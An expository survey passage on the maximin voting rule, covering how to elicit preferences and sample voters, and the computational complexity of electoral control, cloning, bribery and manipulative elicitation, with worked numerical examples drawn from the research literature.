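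The savings were larger when an approximate winner was good enough. In the Dublin data, 5.82 comparisons per voter reduced the minimax regret to 18% of its starting value. The other two strategies needed about 24 to 26 comparisons to do the same. In simulated elections, the strategy needed more questions when voters disagreed more, and almost complete rankings when preferences were nearly random.

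Maximin could need far fewer comparisons than Borda when there is a clear Condorcet winner. In the Dublin data, proving that a candidate beats all 11 rivals would take at least 5.5 comparisons per voter, however well the organiser chose them. At least 1,832 voters must rank the candidate above each rival, and the organiser can't know that a voter ranks a rival lower until that rival has lost a comparison on the voter's ballot. When there is a cycle, the organiser would also have to measure the defeats within it.

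The Dublin ballots come only from the one voter in 12 who ranked every candidate, and these voters may have more definite opinions than the rest. The method also asks one voter one question at a time, which for the Dublin data means about 68,000 questions, each depending on the previous answers. A computer can choose each question in a few milliseconds, but the voters would have to wait for one another.

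An earlier method by Meir Kalech and colleagues avoids most of this waiting. It works in rounds, asking all voters at once for their next favourite candidate until the winner is certain. In their tests with up to 30 voters and 50 candidates, it cut the number of candidates that voters had to rank by 10% to 40%. These tests used Borda and range voting, in which voters give each candidate a numerical rating.

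### What short ballots can miss

Many organisers can question voters only once. They might then ask for a short ballot on which each voter ranks only her top few candidates. This is a form of elicitation if the organiser treats the missing preferences as unknown instead of as ties, and it can lead to the wrong winner. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
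|---|---|
| 40 | B A C |
| 35 | C A B |
| 25 | A B C |

A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so A is the Condorcet winner. If each voter names only a favourite, the organiser sees 40 votes for B, 35 for C and 25 for A. The maximum regrets are 40 for A, 30 for C and 20 for B, so minimax regret selects B. B's actual regret is also 20, because A's maximin score is 60 and B's is 40. Treating the omitted candidates as tied also elects B, which beats A by 40 to 25 and C by 40 to 35.

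Adding voters with the same mix of opinions wouldn't help, because the short ballots would still leave out that C's supporters prefer A to B, which decides the election.

The organiser could instead ask each voter to compare two candidates chosen at random. Each pair would then get about a third of the answers. With 9,000 voters in the same proportions, about 3,000 would compare A with B, and the share preferring A would usually be within two percentage points of 60%. A would almost certainly win. This improves on asking voters for their favourite, even though each voter reveals only one comparison instead of two.

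With only 100 voters, about 33 would compare A with B, and B would beat A among them about 12% of the time. The error from random questions shrinks as the electorate grows, while the error from the short ballots stays the same.

Random questions also become less efficient as the number of candidates rises. If each voter ranks k of the m candidates, chosen at random, the share of voters who compare any particular pair is

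k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

With 50 candidates and five on each ballot, each ballot covers about 0.8% of the pairs, so 10,000 voters would provide about 82 answers per pair. Having so few answers is a particular problem for maximin because each score is the smallest of 49 counts. One unlucky count can lower a candidate's score, and the other 48 cannot offset it. Under Borda, errors in different contests partly cancel out.

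Short ballots that list favourites are better than random samples of comparisons when one candidate is very popular. If more than half the voters put the same candidate first, their ballots prove that this candidate wins, which random samples can't do. Short ballots also gather information mainly about candidates with strong support, instead of asking voters to compare candidates who have no chance of winning.

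In earlier work, Lu and Boutilier proposed using past elections to choose the length of the ballot. The organiser draws sample profiles from that data, shortens their ballots to various lengths, and finds the shortest length that usually keeps the minimax regret low. The method could also be used for maximin, since regret is easy to compute under that rule, but it is reliable only if voters behave as they did before.

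### Asking a sample of the voters

Another way to save effort is to collect full rankings from only some of the voters. Palash Dey and Arnab Bhattacharyya derived bounds on the number of voters needed under many rules. They assume that the margin of victory isn't too small, meaning the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the result.

If the winner's maximin score is G points higher than the runner-up's, and a tie counts as a changed result, the margin of victory is between G/2 and G ballots. Changing one ballot can take at most one point from the winner and give at most one to a rival, so at least G/2 ballots must change. Changing G ballots is always enough to produce a tie. If G ballots that rank the winner above the opponent it does worst against are changed to rank the winner last, its score falls by G.

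Now suppose the margin of victory is known to be at least εn ballots. The winner's lead is then at least a share ε of the electorate. The organiser draws voters at random and elects the maximin winner of the sample. This is the true winner if the sample gives every pairwise share to within less than ε/2. A standard inequality for random samples, applied to all the pairs at once, shows that the probability of an error is at most δ if the sample has at least

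(2/ε²) ln(m(m − 1)/δ)

voters. For ten candidates and a 5% chance of error, this gives:

| Known margin of victory, as a share of voters | Voters to sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 6,000 |
| 1% | 150,000 |

The formula for the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so 1,500 voters are enough for a city or a country. The number of candidates also has little effect. With 20 candidates and a 10% margin, the sample grows only from about 1,500 to 1,790. Halving the margin quadruples the sample.

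This is consistent with the lower bound on communication, which grows with the number of voters. That bound applies to methods that are never wrong, and its proof uses elections that a single vote decides. Sampling allows a small chance of error and can't reliably find the winner of such close elections.

An organiser can combine sampling with short random ballots. If each sampled voter ranks a random three of ten candidates, an average of one voter in 15 compares any given pair, so about 22,500 voters would provide an average of 1,500 answers per pair. That is 15 times as many voters as would be needed if each ranked all ten candidates, but each voter has a much easier task.

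The margin of victory is usually unknown before an election, but a sample can also estimate it. Dey's thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), gives a method for maximin that multiplies the leader's advantage in the sample, scaled up to the whole electorate, by two thirds. If the true lead is G, the true margin is between G/2 and G, so 2G/3 is never wrong by more than a third of the margin. Sampling error can add up to εn ballots to this. The method keeps within these limits with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample contains

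(24/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

votes. With ten candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 14,400 votes for a sampling error of up to 10% of the electorate. For an error of up to 2%, it requires about 360,000, so an election with 100,000 voters could simply count every ballot instead.

Both formulas are guarantees, so smaller samples may often be enough. They apply when every voter is equally likely to be chosen and answers truthfully. If supporters of one candidate are less willing to respond, a larger sample will have the same bias.

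## Interference by an organiser or a briber

The elicitation methods above assume an honest organiser. An organiser with a favourite candidate could change who stands or who votes, which researchers call control, even if every ballot is sincere. In the standard model, the organiser knows how every voter ranks every candidate, including those who have not yet entered. Like manipulation, control can be constructive or destructive, and researchers usually study the unique-winner version.

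The organiser can add candidates or voters from a reserve list, delete existing ones, or partition the candidates or the voters. In a partition of candidates, some compete in a first round, and the winner joins the rest in the final. In a variant, the candidates are split into two groups, each group holds a first round, and the two winners meet in the final. In a partition of voters, which is a very simple model of gerrymandering, two groups of voters each choose among all the candidates, and everyone then votes in a final between the two winners.

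*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) determines how hard control by adding and deleting is under maximin. *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2016) does the same for destructive control by partition of candidates, and *The Last Voting Rule Is Home* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2020) covers the other partition problems. The results for replacing candidates come from an overview cited in *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules*.

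| What the organiser does | To elect a candidate | To stop a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds candidates, up to a limit | NP-complete | Easy |
| Adds any number of candidates | Easy | Easy |
| Deletes candidates | Easy | Easy |
| Replaces candidates | NP-complete | Easy |
| Partitions candidates | NP-complete | Easy |
| Adds, deletes or partitions voters | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Changing the candidates

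Adding a candidate adds one pairwise count to each existing candidate's row, so it can lower existing scores but never raise them. Deleting a candidate removes one count from each remaining row and has the opposite effect.

Deleting candidates can't lower a remaining candidate's score, so deletions are easy to plan. An organiser who wants p to win picks a target score k and deletes every candidate against whom p has fewer than k votes, because p can't reach k while any of them is standing. The organiser must then delete any rival who still scores k or more. The organiser repeats this for each possible target and chooses the plan with the fewest deletions.

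Suppose the organiser wants A to win the nine-voter election that D won as a Condorcet loser. A has 6 votes against B, 5 against D and 3 against C. The organiser would have to delete all three rivals with a target score of 3, but only C with a target of 5, since A beats both B and D. Deleting candidates cannot defeat a Condorcet winner, because that candidate still beats every remaining rival.

An organiser who can add any number of candidates can use the same method. The organiser adds the whole reserve list and can then drop any reserve candidate without penalty. A limit on newcomers makes the problem hard because the organiser must choose among them. In the hardness proof by Faliszewski and colleagues, all existing candidates start with equal scores, and each newcomer takes one point from each of exactly three of p's rivals and none from p. If p has 3k rivals, an organiser who can add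 only k newcomers has to solve the exact cover problem.

To stop a candidate d from winning, an organiser never needs to add more than two candidates, one to hold d's score down and another to match or beat it, so the organiser can try every pair. Partitioning the candidates to stop d is also easy. Leaving draws aside, the organiser puts d in a first-round group with one candidate who beats d head to head. If no candidate does, d is the Condorcet winner and wins every round.

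These cases are easy only if the organiser can pick candidates one at a time. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* reports that when deleting one candidate also removes a group of others, destructive deletion is NP-hard under maximin even with five voters.

### Changing the voters

An added voter affects every pairwise contest at once. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that an organiser who adds voters has to accept the ballots they bring, while members of an insincere coalition can vote however they like.

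Suppose the candidates are p, d and six others, numbered 1 to 6. Eight voters have already registered:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | d 1 2 3 4 5 6 p |
| 2 | p 1 2 3 4 5 6 d |
| 2 | p d 1 2 3 4 5 6 |

Both p and d score 4, and the numbered candidates score at most 2. The organiser can register two of these three voters:

- 4 5 6 p 1 2 3 d
- 1 2 3 p 4 5 6 d
- 1 2 6 p 3 4 5 d

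All three unregistered voters rank d last, so adding any of them leaves d's score at 4. To reach 5, p needs another vote against each of the six numbered candidates, but each new voter ranks p above only three of them. Adding the first two voters gives p a vote against all six, so p wins. Adding the first and third leaves p tied with d, because both rank candidate 6 above p. Faliszewski and colleagues turn exact cover problems into elections of this kind, with one unregistered voter for each set.

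The difficulty disappears if the reserve list contains enough voters who rank p first, because the organiser can keep adding them until p is the Condorcet winner.

Preventing a candidate from winning is computationally easy for a coalition of insincere voters, because they can all rank that candidate last, but it is NP-complete for an organiser who can only choose among fixed ballots.

Partitioning the voters can defeat even a Condorcet winner, but only by keeping that candidate out of the final. In the earlier two-district example, C is the Condorcet winner among all nine voters, but one district has a three-way tie and the other elects A. A wins if nobody advances from a tie, because A is then alone in the final, but C reaches the final and wins if all the tied candidates advance. Maushagen and Rothe proved that the partition problem is NP-complete under either treatment of ties.

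### Cloning a rival

An organiser might add clones of a rival instead of finding a strong newcomer, since clones can hurt one another under maximin. In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) worked out when this can succeed.

Cloning can make a losing candidate c win exactly when c is Pareto undominated, meaning that for every rival, at least one voter prefers c to that rival. If every voter preferred the same rival to c, c would score 0 whichever candidates the organiser cloned. Here a tie for first place counts as a win, and it is enough that c wins under at least one ordering of the clones on the ballots.

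In the 100-voter election used to illustrate burying, A wins with a score of 55 and B has 45. Suppose the organiser replaces A with three clones, and the voters rank them as follows:

| Voters | Order of the clones |
|---|---|
| 34 | A₁ A₂ A₃ |
| 33 | A₂ A₃ A₁ |
| 33 | A₃ A₁ A₂ |

Each clone now loses to another clone by at least 66 to 34, so B wins. Two clones would not be enough, because one of them would have at least half the votes against the other and would still outscore B. In general, if there are n voters and candidate c has a score of s, the organiser needs n/s clones, rounded up, of every rival who scores more than s.

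However, the organiser can't control how voters order the clones. If everyone orders them the same way, the top clone keeps A's original score, so cloning is never certain to work under maximin. Elkind and colleagues also tried random orders in the hardest case, where c scores only 1 and every clone must lose to another on all but one ballot. This happened once in a million trials with five voters and 20 clones, and never in a million trials with seven voters and either 20 or 50 clones. A candidate like B doesn't need such lopsided defeats among the clones, so these figures are a poor guide to its chances. Under plurality, by contrast, the organiser can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as they like by adding enough clones, provided at least one voter ranks c first.

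### Paying voters to change their ballots

In the simplest model of bribery, the briber can rewrite the whole ballots of up to k voters. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, under maximin, it is NP-hard to decide whether this is enough to elect a given candidate or to stop one from winning. In their proof for electing a candidate, the briber's preferred candidate, p, trails the leader by 2k − 1 points. Each bribe can change a score by at most one, so the k bribes must together raise p's score by k and lower the leader's by k. The briber therefore has to find k voters whose rewritten ballots can do both.

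A voter may ask for less money to make a small change than a large one. In *Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009), the briber pays for each swap of two neighbouring candidates in a voter's ranking, and the price can depend on the voter and the pair. The cheapest way to turn one ranking into another is to swap once each pair that the two rankings order differently. Turning abc into cba, for example, takes three swaps.

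The price of one new ballot is therefore easy to compute, but finding the cheapest set of changes that elects p is hard. The proof reduces the possible-winner problem to swap bribery. It completes each partial vote in any way that fits the known comparisons, and sets the price of reversing a comparison at 1 if it was known and 0 if it was not. A briber with a budget of 0 can then make p win exactly when p is a possible winner. Swap bribery is NP-complete under maximin, although it is easy for any fixed number of candidates.

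Elkind and colleagues also considered a briber who can pay voters only to move p up in their rankings, which resembles an ordinary campaign for p. Under maximin, this problem, called shift bribery, is NP-complete too. It is easy under rules that give one point to each of a voter's top k candidates.

A briber with money to spare can avoid the search. Suppose there are m candidates, every swap costs the same, and p is f votes short of a majority in its worst contest. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that m²f swaps are always enough to make p the Condorcet winner. The cheapest bribe can cost much less. In the nine-voter election, A is two votes short against C, so the formula gives an upper bound of 32 swaps. But two swaps are enough, because A beats every other candidate if the two voters with the ranking BCAD each swap C and A.

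### Choosing which questions to ask

An organiser can also influence the result by collecting only some of the voters' preferences. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) studies an elicitor who knows all the rankings and decides which comparisons each voter reports. The voters answer truthfully.

The outcome depends on how the rule treats missing answers. Dey uses Lu and Boutilier's minimax regret to extend maximin to partial votes. The winner is the candidate with the smallest maximum regret, which is the furthest its score could be behind the best score.

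In the same 100-voter election, 80 voters rank C last. An elicitor who favours C can question only the 20 voters who rank C first, asking each to compare C with A and with B. C is then guaranteed at least 20 votes in each contest, and neither rival can get more than 80 against C, so C's maximum regret is 60. Given only these answers, A and B could each score 0 while C scores 100, so each has a maximum regret of 100. C therefore has the lowest maximum regret and wins after 40 truthful answers.

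An elicitor can give any candidate c the lowest maximum regret if c's maximin score on the full ballots is above 0. The elicitor asks each voter only about c and the candidates she ranks below c. If there are n voters and c's full score is s, c's maximum regret is at most n − s, while every rival's is n. Candidates with a score of 0 are the only ones the elicitor can't help, and also the only ones cloning can't help. An elicitor who can discard unfavourable answers doesn't need to know the rankings in advance.

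As a defence, Dey proposes setting a minimum number of voters who must compare each pair of candidates. The minimum can differ from pair to pair. Deciding whether the elicitor can still make c the only winner is then NP-complete under maximin.

In the proof, the elicitor may skip the comparison between c and another candidate, d, on only a few ballots. Each of these ballots ranks certain rivals above d, and d above c. Asking about c and d would therefore reveal that those rivals are above c, while skipping the question leaves this unknown and increases the rivals' maximum regret. For c to win, every rival in a particular group must be ranked above d on at least one ballot where the question is skipped, so the elicitor has to solve a version of the set cover problem.

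The minimums in this proof are very uneven. Every voter must compare d with each candidate other than c, while many other pairs have a minimum of 0. Dey leaves open whether the problem is still hard when the minimum is the same for every pair. Choosing the questions at random would be a more direct defence, since the elicitor could no longer select them.

### How much protection hardness gives

Computation is no obstacle to an organiser who can delete candidates or add as many as they like, or to an elicitor who faces no minimums. Preventing these attacks requires rules about who may stand and which questions voters must answer. Computational hardness could hinder an organiser who can add only a limited number of candidates, anyone selecting or dividing the voters, and a briber on a tight budget, but it is only a worst-case guarantee.

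Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, show that this protection can be weak. They wrote hard deletion problems, including the deletion of voters under maximin, as systems of inequalities with whole-number unknowns. A standard solver on an ordinary personal computer quickly found the smallest successful set of deletions in all their test elections, which came from the PrefLib collection of preference data.

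An attacker may also settle for a plan that isn't optimal. For example, an organiser who can get away with deleting 12 voters has little reason to care whether 10 would have been enough. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025) argues that anyone who treats NP-hardness as protection must also show that approximation algorithms don't undermine it.

Swap bribery with free swaps is an exception. *Multivariate Analyis of Swap Bribery* (2010) points out that approximating the lowest cost within any factor is NP-hard under maximin when swaps can be free. If the cheapest bribery costs nothing, any approximation must also cost nothing, so finding one would solve the possible-winner problem. This argument doesn't apply if every swap has a positive price.
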